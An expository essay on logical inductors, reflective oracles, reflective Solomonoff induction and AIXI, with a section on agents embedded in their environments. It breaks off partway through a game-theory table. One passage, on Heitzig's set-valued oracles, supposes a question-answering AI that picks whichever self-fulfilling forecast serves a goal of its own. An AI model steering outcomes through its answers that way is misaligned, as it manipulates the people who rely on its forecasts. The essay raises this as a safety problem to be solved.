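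We calculate a trader's wealth under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems released so far, so a trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Peano arithmetic proves neither Gödel's sentence G nor its negation, but it proves "G or not G". If G costs 20 cents and "not G" costs 30 cents, a trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5 for shares that are certain to be worth $10 in total.

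A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes these traders as having finite risk tolerance. An older test of rational belief, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, requires that no bookmaker can offer bets that the believer is sure to lose. A bookmaker who has worked out one more digit of π than the believer can always offer such bets. The logical induction criterion excludes only strategies that can be computed efficiently and would keep winning without limit.

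### A program that sets the prices

Logical inductors exist for every deductive process, and Garrabrant and colleagues give a program for one. Each day the program combines a growing list of efficient traders into one large trader, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those that join later. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on, however the unproved sentences turn out. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

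The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each sentence it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the single-valued counterpart of Kakutani's, the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. Because the trader deals in only finitely many sentences on a given day and a close approximation is good enough, the program can try one list of fractions after another until it finds a suitable one.

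The resulting prices can be accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n. For every large enough n, its price is close to $1 by day n, even if running the program on input n would take until long after that day. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying at that price and waiting for the proof.

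A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic comes to trust Peano arithmetic in the same way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles strictly between $0 and $1, since the theory neither proves nor refutes that sentence. Some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable, because if a program can approximate a reasoner's final beliefs, the reasoner cannot be both coherent in the limit and certain of every true statement about all numbers, even after seeing all the examples.

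### Prices of sentences about prices

The program that sets the prices is an ordinary computation, so sentences of arithmetic can describe it. The market therefore has to price claims about its own prices, including today's.

The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues covers lists of claims that a program can write down efficiently, one for each day, but guarantees nothing about individual claims. For example, if Aₙ is the nth sentence on such a list, the theorem applies to claims of the form "today's price of Aₙ is between 60 and 80 cents". Given a margin that shrinks towards zero, such as one cent divided by n, the price of the claim is close to $1 when the price of Aₙ is inside the interval by more than the margin, and close to zero when it is outside by more than the margin. The error in the claim's price also shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem exempts prices very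 near 60 or 80 cents, for the same reason that the reflection principle uses open intervals.

For example, we can change the threshold in M and, for each day n, let Mₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents".

| Price on day n | Is Mₙ true? | Profitable trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | yes | buy | 50 cents |
| 79 cents | yes | buy | 21 cents |
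| 80 cents | no | sell | 80 cents |
| 81 cents | no | sell | 81 cents |
| 95 cents | no | sell | 95 cents |

Suppose the price of Mₙ is 79 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader buys one share on such a day, waits until the deductive process confirms that the price was below 80 cents, and then buys again at the next opportunity. It never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks as much as 80 cents, and it gains at least 21 cents each time. To keep the strategy continuous, the trader buys less as the price rises above 79 cents and nothing at 79.5 cents or more, so every share it buys is still in a true sentence.

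Another trader can sell in the same way whenever the price is 81 cents or more. Since neither trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of Mₙ eventually stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any smaller margin, so the price converges to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result paradox resistance and prove it for every threshold strictly between $0 and $1.

The price cannot stay at exactly 80 cents. Every Mₙ would then be false, and a trader who sold one share a day would collect $8 in ten days and pay nothing out. If the price were always just below 80 cents, every Mₙ would be true, and a trader who bought one share a day would pay about $8 for shares worth $10. Neither strategy makes a profit if the price is just below 80 cents on eight days out of ten and at or just above it on the other two.

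So the price keeps crossing the threshold by amounts too small for any trader to react to in time. The proportion of true sentences among the Mₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 percent, and no efficient strategy finds a lasting bias in the price. To the traders, the truth of Mₙ looks like a biased coin toss, although a deterministic program sets the price. Once day n is over, anyone who computes the price to enough decimal places can see whether Mₙ was true, and its price then moves to $1 or to zero.

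### Trusting one's later prices

A logical inductor's current probability for a claim also approaches the probability it expects to assign later. Suppose a share in A costs 40 cents today, and the market's average estimate of next month's price is 60 cents. A trader can buy the share for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever the share costs next month. Next month the trader sells the share and uses the proceeds to keep the promise, leaving a risk-free profit of 20 cents. Bundles of shares in claims like "next month's price is above 30 cents" can stand in for the promise. If such opportunities kept coming up, an efficient trader could exploit the market, so today's price has to approach the expected later price.

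The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, a logical inductor assigns A a probability of at least about 0.95 conditional on its later probability for A being above 0.95, even if its current probability for A is low. This is close to the principle "whatever I come to believe is probably true". Löb's theorem prevents the proof-based agent with the greenhouse from accepting the corresponding principle about its proofs.

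Taken literally, the rough version is false. Let A be the sentence "my probability for this sentence next month will be below 0.5". Given that next month's probability will be 0.5 or more, A is certainly false, so a sensible reasoner should give it a probability of 0, not 0.5. The precise theorem therefore replaces the condition "above 0.5" with a sliding weight. Cases where the later probability is clearly above the threshold count fully, cases just above it count in part, and cases at or below it do not count. The reasoner can still disagree with its later self when a sharp condition reveals whether the sentence is true. But if it learns only that next month's probability for A will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A a probability of about 0.5.

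### Slow convergence and untested actions

These results are about the long run. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. There is also no general way to tell when the long run has begun. If a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1, we could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. We would search for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is ever outside a margin after the day calculated for it. This eventually happens if the sentence is not a theorem, because its price settles below $1. Since no program can decide which sentences are theorems, no program can calculate these days. The final prices are limit-computable, which means that a program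 can approximate them increasingly well but cannot calculate how close its approximations are.

The running time is enormous because the algorithm finds each day's prices by blind search through lists of fractions, and the combined trader draws on a list that eventually includes every efficient strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a figure, because the time depends on the order in which the program tries things. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also does not select which sentences to work on, so it may spend most of its time on sentences irrelevant to the problem at hand.

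Accurate beliefs about its later beliefs are not enough for an agent, because it must also judge actions it may never take. Suppose program A can install program B in the greenhouse on any day, and uses a logical inductor to decide. On a given day, "A installs B" costs a tenth of a cent, and so does "A installs B and the greenhouse freezes". Dividing the second price by the first gives a probability of 1 that the greenhouse freezes if A installs B, so A doesn't install B, and both sentences are false. A trader who knows that B is safe can earn only a tenth of a cent per share by selling the second sentence. If the two prices shrink fast enough each day, the trader's total profit stays bounded, and the logical induction criterion allows A to be wrong about B forever.

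Occasional experiments would help, because traders could then make money by correcting the estimate. But trying out an untested successor, even rarely, may be the very risk an agent wants to avoid. The 2025 tiling results of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport approach the problem in terms of action, but they don't provide a practical way to choose a successor.

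## Programs that can ask an oracle about their own output

A logical inductor's forecasts of its own prices become accurate only in the long run, but a reflective oracle makes exact self-forecasts possible from the start. In computability theory, an oracle is an idealised black box that a program can consult for answers it could not calculate itself. No program can fully imitate a reflective oracle. Here an observation is a probability forecast of a program's output, and a meta-observation is a forecast about a program that uses such forecasts.

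### One step behind

The best-known oracle determines whether an ordinary program will eventually halt. It does not do this for programs that consult the oracle, since one of them could ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicted.

Prediction has the same problem. No predictor whose forecasts a program can calculate with an oracle A does well on every bit sequence that programs can produce with A. Given such a predictor, a program can use A to estimate each forecast to within 0.1 and output whichever bit looks less likely. The predictor then gives each bit that arrives a probability of at most 0.6, so it never learns the program's simple rule.

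If an oracle A always gives the same answer to the same question, programs that use A have a best predictor, but it needs more than A. Ray Solomonoff described the basic case, without an oracle, in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction mixes the forecasts of all programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. Its forecasts are limit-computable but not computable. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same gap appears for programs that use A. A halting oracle for these programs would supply the forecasts that A can't. But programs could then consult this stronger oracle too, and their best predictor would need a still stronger one.

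The result is a hierarchy of oracles, much like Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each predictor is one level above the programs it predicts. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) objects that real agents cannot be more powerful than the environment that contains them.

### The threshold rule

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the ladder by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Their programs can toss coins with any fractional bias and can consult an oracle, O. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p when M itself runs with O. The oracle is reflective if it follows this rule:

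- if the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes;
- if the probability is less than p, it always answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer yes with any probability.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a query is repeated. The rule applies to every M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1.

Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M is likelier to return 1 than 0, by sending it M's own text with p = ½. M returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Kleene's theorem guarantees that M can obtain its own text.

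| Oracle's chance of answering yes | M's chance of returning 1 | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no particular answer |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always no |
| 1 | 0 | always no |

Only the middle row is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes with probability exactly one half. M then returns 1 half the time, the only case where the rule permits a random answer. If M asked about a threshold of 0.8, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.2, and M would return 1 with probability 0.8. By contrast, in a logical inductor, the price of the corresponding sentence only converges to 80 cents.

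A box with an inverter could therefore have an exact forecast of its next digit, provided the forecast is a probability rather than a definite answer. If someone else puts M's query to the oracle, the oracle answers with a separate toss, so the answer doesn't help predict what M will return.

### Why such an oracle exists

The table covers one program, but the oracle has to satisfy the rule for all of them at once, including programs that ask about each other in circles. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle with two infinite lists. The first gives the chance of a yes to every query, and the second gives every program's chance of returning 1. They treat a program paused partway through its run as a program in its own right, so each step links entries in the second list:

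- After an ordinary step, the program's chance equals that of the program it has become.
- At a coin toss, it is the weighted average of the chances for the two continuations.
- At an oracle call, it is also a weighted average, with the weights taken from the first list.
- When the program halts, its chance is 1 if it returns 1, and 0 if it returns 0.

For any pair of lists, these conditions and the threshold rule determine which pairs may come next. A pair that may follow itself describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists.

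The theorem applies because the oracle can randomise. At an exact tie, the oracle may answer yes with any probability from 0 to 1, which fills the same gap as the vertical line in the proof of the reflection principle. If the oracle had to give a definite yes or no, the gap would remain.

Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary construction for a finite set of queries that refer only to one another, with a limit on how often each program consults the oracle. They turn the queries into a game and take the oracle's answers from a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For three queries with at most two oracle calls each, the game has fifteen players.

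Programs that may run forever need one more convention. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. In Kusum's version, the oracle treats the chance of a 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. This completes the program by dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

No program can calculate the oracle's answers, because the contrarian argument would then apply again. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a variant that a program can calculate exactly, but this variant answers only queries about programs that finish quickly.

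### The closure theorem

Fix one reflective oracle, O. Kusum's hypotheses are the programs that consult O, take a history of bits, and return the next bit, with any missing probability completed as above. The hypothesis class contains its own best predictor, which Kusum writes as ξᴼ. For every hypothesis ν and every finite string of bits σ,

ξᴼ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(σ),

where ν(σ) is the probability that ν gives to a sequence starting with σ, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. For example, if a hypothesis has a ten-bit description, then ξᴼ gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property is called dominance. However well a hypothesis fits the data, its lead over the predictor never exceeds a fixed factor.

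Solomonoff's predictor also dominates its class, but programs in that class cannot calculate its forecasts. A program with access to O can approximate the forecasts of ξᴼ to any precision.

The closure theorem uses a precise definition of when one hypothesis is computable from another's forecasts. Let ρ and μ be hypotheses that assign probabilities to sequences of bits. μ is computable from the forecasts of ρ if a single program can approximate μ's forecasts after any history, to any accuracy, given approximations to ρ's forecasts. The program must work with every source of correct approximations, however that source rounds its numbers. Forecasts after a history with probability zero may take any value.

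The theorem states that if ρ is in the class and μ is computable from the forecasts of ρ, then μ is in the class too. The proof builds a program for μ:

1. Run the program that converts ρ's forecasts into μ's, and use O to supply the approximations it requests.
2. Store every approximation. O may answer at random at a threshold, so asking twice about the same forecast could give two different approximations. Reusing the first one ensures that all the approximations fit a single source.
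3. The result is an approximation, as close as necessary, to μ's probability that the next bit is 1. Generate a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, until it is clearly above or below that probability. Return 1 if it is below and 0 if it is above.
4. This program consults only O and halts with probability 1, so completing it changes nothing. Its probabilities are those of μ, so μ is in the class.

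When ρ is ξᴼ, this is closure under self-observation for a predictor. The predictor covers even hypotheses that refer to its own forecasts, such as "the next bit is 1 with half the probability that ξᴼ gives it".

### Learning half of a pattern

Suppose every even bit in a sequence copies the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. A person would soon notice the copying, but in 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, the predictor's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

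The usual guarantee for Solomonoff induction doesn't apply here, because it covers sequences that some hypothesis in the class generates, and no program generates the odd bits. A hypothesis that copies at even positions and uses the predictor's forecasts at odd ones would solve this, but it may not be in the ordinary predictor's class, because programs cannot compute that predictor's forecasts. The closure theorem guarantees that it is in the reflective predictor's class.

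The hypothesis, ν, makes the same forecasts as ξᴼ at odd positions, so the ratio of ξᴼ(σ) to ν(σ) doesn't change there. At even positions, ν gives the correct bit probability 1, so the ratio is the product of the probabilities that ξᴼ has given to the correct bits at those positions so far. By dominance, this product never falls below 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of a description of ν.

If k is 20, the product always stays above about one in a million. The predictor can then give the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times, because 132 such probabilities would bring the product below that bound. The same reasoning works for any other value below 1, so the probability of the correct even bit approaches 1 on every sequence that obeys the rule, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

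Closure is one remedy for rules of this kind, and rescaling the ordinary predictor's forecasts is another. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it mixes stop producing output. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if we rescale them to add up to 1, the predictor learns every computable rule that fixes selected bits. They left open whether it also learns rules that fix only the probabilities of selected bits. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor does, but this doesn't settle the question for the ordinary one.

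### What the error bound means

Kusum's general result covers rules that, for each history, set only a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability that the next bit is 1. One such rule is "after two 1s, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". The copying rule sets both limits equal to the previous bit at even positions. At odd positions, it sets l to 0 and u to 1, which allows any probability.

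Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast for bit t to the permitted range, which is zero if the forecast lies inside it. If a program can compute l and u, and the data come from any source that respects them, then

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · ln 2.

E is the average over the sequences the source might produce. The source need not be computable. K(l, u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both limits, so simpler rules have a smaller bound. C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the encoding of programs, but not on the rule. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits into natural logarithms, and the 2 comes from an inequality relating differences in probability to differences in logarithmic score. The proof compares ξᴼ with a hypothesis that moves each of ξᴼ's forecasts to the nearest permitted value. This hypothesis is in the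 class by the closure theorem.

If K(l, u) + C is 300, the squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to at most about 104 on average. The forecast therefore misses the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most about 10,400 times on average, since each such miss adds more than 0.01 to the total. Because the total is finite, the errors also shrink to zero with probability 1. The bound does not give a time by which this happens, and no program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every rule.

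A bound of the same form applies to the contrarian, which is in the class. The contrarian asks O whether ξᴼ gives a 1 a probability greater than ½, and returns the opposite of the answer. Whenever the forecast is above or below ½, the contrarian's next bit is certain and the forecast for it is off by more than ½, which adds more than ¼ to the total of squared errors. If the total is at most 104, this happens fewer than 416 times on average. After that the forecast is exactly ½ and the oracle answers at random. Its answers approach fair coin tosses, and so do the contrarian's bits, which makes ½ the right forecast.

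Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If the predictor keeps making forecasts between 60 and 70 percent, the share of 1s among the bits that received those forecasts ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it, as long as forecasts near the edges of the range get only partial weight.

### The whole class in one set of forecasts

According to the closure theorem, everything computable from the forecasts of ξᴼ is in the class. Is everything in the class also computable from those forecasts?

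Dominance does not guarantee that one distribution can be computed from another's forecasts. Kusum shows that for any ρ that gives every finite string a positive probability, there is a μ that always stays within a factor of two of ρ but is not computable from ρ's forecasts. The proof encodes an uncomputable string of digits in small differences between μ and ρ. But this μ may lie outside the class, so the example leaves the question about ξᴼ open.

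Kusum instead builds a second predictor for which the answer is yes. It stores the class in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. These forecasts hardly matter, because a sequence can begin with at most one of these histories. Kusum numbers all pairs of a hypothesis and a history, and uses the nth special history to store the forecast for the nth pair. If that forecast is p, the new predictor gives a 1 the probability (1 + p)/3 there. Everywhere else it copies ξᴼ. For example, a forecast of 0.6 for the fifth pair becomes a forecast of about 0.533 after the history 11110, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers the original.

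The stored values lie between ⅓ and ⅔, and at most one affects any given sequence. So the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξᴼ gives it, and it still dominates the class. The class now consists of exactly the hypotheses that are computable from the new predictor's forecasts.

This is more storage than learning, because recovering a hypothesis may require looking up forecasts for histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the standard predictor ξᴼ has the same property and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

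### The converse of Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from a complete list of functions. The existence proofs for reflective oracles and logical inductors use a different family of fixed-point theorems, such as Brouwer's, which implies that every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Scott Garrabrant asked whether the two families are connected. His *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) asks for a space X and a continuous map that assigns to each point of X a continuous function from X to [0, 1], with every such function assigned to at least one point. If such a space and map exist, Brouwer's theorem for the interval follows from Lawvere's.

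The points of X are meant to be agents. Each agent observes one other agent and chooses between two actions, so its policy is a function from agents to probabilities. The list would ensure that every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

Diagonal arguments usually rule out such lists, but they need a continuous map without a fixed point, and by Brouwer's theorem every continuous map from the interval to itself has one. If we replace the interval with a circle, the list is impossible, because a slight rotation moves every point.

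The match between agents and policies also cannot be one to one and continuous in both directions. If it were, Lawvere's proof would give a rule that picks a fixed point of every map and varies continuously with the map, but no such rule exists. For example, a map whose graph crosses the diagonal at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 has three fixed points. Lowering the graph enough leaves only the one near 0.1, and raising it enough leaves only the one near 0.9. The chosen fixed point therefore has to jump somewhere as the graph moves from the lower position to the higher one.

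*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) gives a positive answer with "computable with O" in place of "continuous". The result can be pictured as a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are inputs, where each entry is the program's chance of returning 1. Eisenstat proves that a single program with access to O can produce the whole table, and that every function from whole numbers to probabilities that is computable with O appears as a row. The usual diagonal argument shows that ordinary programs cannot do the equivalent for functions that always return a number. With O, replacing each diagonal entry p with 1 − p gives a function that does have a row, and the entry where that row meets the diagonal is ½.

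The main step replaces each program with one that always halts. The replacement asks O whether the original's chance of returning 1 is above ½, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it returns 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. On tails, it repeats the procedure, this time comparing the chance with the midpoint of the half that the answer indicated. If the original returns 1 with probability 0.7, the replacement returns 1 with probability ½ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which equals 0.7. Eisenstat then derives Brouwer's theorem from the table, but acknowledges that the derivation is circular because the proof that O exists uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

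In *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) argues that the answer to the original question about spaces is no whenever the set of continuous functions has the standard kind of topology the problem needs. Lawvere's proof is constructive and Brouwer's theorem is not, so the list itself would have to supply all the nonconstructive information. McCallum instead proposes giving the same set of agents two topologies, one finer than the other. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) cautions that this substitute needs a further condition that does not follow from having the list.

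Changing the logic is another way to get a list. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, construct a mathematical universe in which all the numbers in [0, 1] can be listed using the whole numbers, and so can all infinite sequences of such numbers. Brouwer's theorem then follows directly from Lawvere's. Excluded middle and a weak form of the axiom of choice both fail in this universe. The construction starts from a sequence of numbers, discovered by Joseph Miller, that contains every number in [0, 1] that a program can compute from it without the result depending on how the sequence is written down. For instance, the result must be the same whether ½ appears in binary as 0.1000… or as 0.0111…. The usual diagonal procedure does not meet this condition, because its choices close to a boundary depend on the notation. Miller's proof that such a sequence exists uses a generalisation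 of Kakutani's theorem.

### Many consistent oracles

The threshold rule determines how the oracle must respond to the program that reverses its answer, but not to a program that returns 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The second program's chance of returning 1 equals the oracle's chance of answering yes, and the rule allows that chance to be 0, ½ or 1. Kripke's truth-teller can likewise have more than one consistent value.

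We can write infinitely many versions of this program by adding instructions that do nothing. The existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues lets us choose 0 or 1 for each version separately and still complete the rest of the oracle. There are therefore as many reflective oracles as infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Most of these oracles are not limit-computable, because there are only countably many programs to approximate them.

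The choice of oracle matters when programs interact. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to keep to the same side. They can both keep left, both keep right, or each toss a fair coin, and all three are Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. The oracle therefore coordinates the players, and the theory doesn't explain how players without one would agree.

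*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats this freedom as a safety problem for AI systems that are meant only to answer questions, not to pursue goals. Suppose a startup's founder asks such a system how likely the company is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. If the system announces 0.1, the true chance becomes 0.1, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. By picking one of these numbers, the system is deciding the company's chance of success, and a capable system might learn to pick whichever serves a goal of its own.

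Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. Write f(C) for the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) for the chance if it gives no answer. The announced set has to satisfy

C = the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any part of C.

So if readers act on only part of the oracle's set, the resulting chance is still in the set, and every value in the set would result from acting on some part of it. The weaker condition that f(C) belongs to C would not be enough, because {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and the oracle would still have to choose between them.

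Enlarging C can only add values to the right-hand side, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem there is a smallest set that satisfies the equation. The oracle reports this set, which can be found by starting with f(∅) and repeatedly adding the reactions to every part of the set so far, taking limits where necessary. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup, the chance is 0.4 when the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling number gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90.

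The two approaches differ most clearly on the inverter. Suppose a device prints 1 if the midpoint of the announced set is below ½ or if there is no announcement, and prints 0 otherwise. Heitzig's procedure starts with the value 1, adds 0 as the reaction to {1}, and stops at {0, 1}, which is consistent but rules out neither outcome. The reflective oracle gives a more informative answer, ½, but only because its programs cannot test whether a probability is exactly ½. A device that could read a printed forecast of exactly ½ would print 0, making the forecast wrong. Randomising therefore suits programs that can only query thresholds, but a public forecast is better given as a set because people see the answer itself.

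Even with a fixed rule for choosing the set, someone has to decide between the smallest set and the variant that includes all self-fulfilling numbers. The oracle also has to estimate f for every answer it might have given, although only the answer it gives is ever tested. Heitzig lists both as open problems.

### One oracle for everyone

Reflective oracles also require all parties to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this a critical assumption and concede that it is hard to justify. Suppose one driver's oracle settles on driving on the left and the other's on the right. Each driver models the other as a program that consults the driver's own oracle, so each is certain that the other will choose the same side, and they collide. One oracle's threshold rule guarantees nothing about programs that consult another, and the closure theorem holds only within the class that belongs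 to a single oracle O.

A stronger reflective oracle could cover programs that use either of the two original oracles, but programs that consult the stronger one may lie beyond both originals, so the need for a stronger oracle could recur. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest imagining a world whose physical laws refer to the oracle, so that everyone has access to the same one. In a world without such laws, the parties could at best run the same program for approximating a limit-computable oracle. They would have to agree on that program beforehand, and none of them could tell how close its current answers were to the oracle's.

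## Agents whose hypotheses include themselves

A reflective predictor, which only observes, covers every hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts. An agent also acts, and its actions become part of the data it has to explain. Here an observation is a probability an agent assigns to what it will perceive next, and a meta-observation is a probability it assigns to its own actions or to those of agents predicting it. Closure requires the agent's hypothesis class to include worlds that contain the agent.

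### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for any environment that a program can simulate. At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If m is the last step it plans for, its action at step t is

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what each ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

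- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the weight AIXI gives to receiving these percepts if it takes these actions. Every program that prints the percepts when given the actions adds 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff induction. A program has to print each percept before it reads the next action.
- [rₜ + … + rₘ] is the total reward still to come.
- Each Σ adds up the possible percepts at one step, because AIXI does not control them.
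- Each max picks the best action at one step, given everything before it, so the plan can react to what happens.
- The argmax is the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history so far. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing "up" and nothing for "down", while a 12-bit program does the reverse. "Up" scores 1/1,024 and "down" scores 1/4,096, so AIXI presses "up". If it gets no reward, the shorter program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum.

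AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, because the class contains only programs and no program can do what AIXI does. A program that imitates AIXI has to pick the action with the highest value from estimates that keep changing. It may print "left" and then calculate that "right" is better, when it can no longer change its output. A version of AIXI that only has to come close to the best action is limit-computable, but that is still too hard for the programs in that class. So if AIXI shares a world with a second AIXI, the true environment is not among its hypotheses, and the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate doesn't apply.

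AIXI also stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison between AIXI and someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never suspects that the game is running them. Demski and Garrabrant use the same comparison to explain what an embedded agent lacks. Like AIXI, the player has fixed input and output channels, can hold the whole game in mind, never has to think about themselves, and isn't made of the same parts as the game. AIXI's hypotheses can describe a rock falling on the computer that runs it, but only as a change in its percepts, and none of them describes its choices as something the rock could alter.

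### One distribution for actions and percepts

The obvious repair is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and use one universal distribution to predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed it fails, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, it presses the left button 90 percent of the time and the machine works. In the other, it presses left 10 percent of the time and the machine is broken. When it presses left, its probability that the machine works rises from 50 to 90 percent, although pressing the button doesn't affect whether the machine works. AIXI's actions never change the weights of its hypotheses in this way.

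Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives its choice as the reward. We measure how well an agent learns this by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the rewards so far. As with the reflective predictor's forecasts of copied bits, AIXI's product never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the actions are, so its probability for the correct reward must approach 1. But for joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives the product to zero. The proof adapts the argument that ordinary Solomonoff induction fails on selected bits.

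That sequence comes from an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI's own actions, like AIXI's, are too hard for any program in its class to produce. But a deployed agent chooses its own actions, and an agent that understood the copying environment would choose 1 every time, which is trivial to compute and which joint AIXI would learn to predict. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI ever produces a sequence that defeats its own predictions, so the theorem shows a gap in its guarantees but doesn't show that it behaves badly.

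Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to 1 closes part of the gap. Its probability for the correct percept then approaches 1 in every computable deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It is not known whether the same holds in environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that uses joint AIXI's hypotheses but updates their weights only in response to percepts. This mixture learns the copying rule whatever actions are taken, because it does at least as well as AIXI up to a constant factor. But unlike joint AIXI, it can't learn about the world from its own actions.

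### A grain of truth

Other agents make the problem harder, because their behaviour depends on what they expect from the first agent. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see every move, and always choose the best response to their beliefs about each other. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually behave almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

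One solution is Kalai and Lehrer's own example, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The class contains one strategy for each possible date to start defecting. Each strategy cooperates until its date or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One more strategy has no date and never defects first.

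Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will either defect from round 3 onward or never defect first, and that a point in each round is worth 90 percent of a point in the round before. The table gives her total score for each plan.

| Ann's plan | Bob defects from round 3 | Bob never defects first |
|---|---|---|
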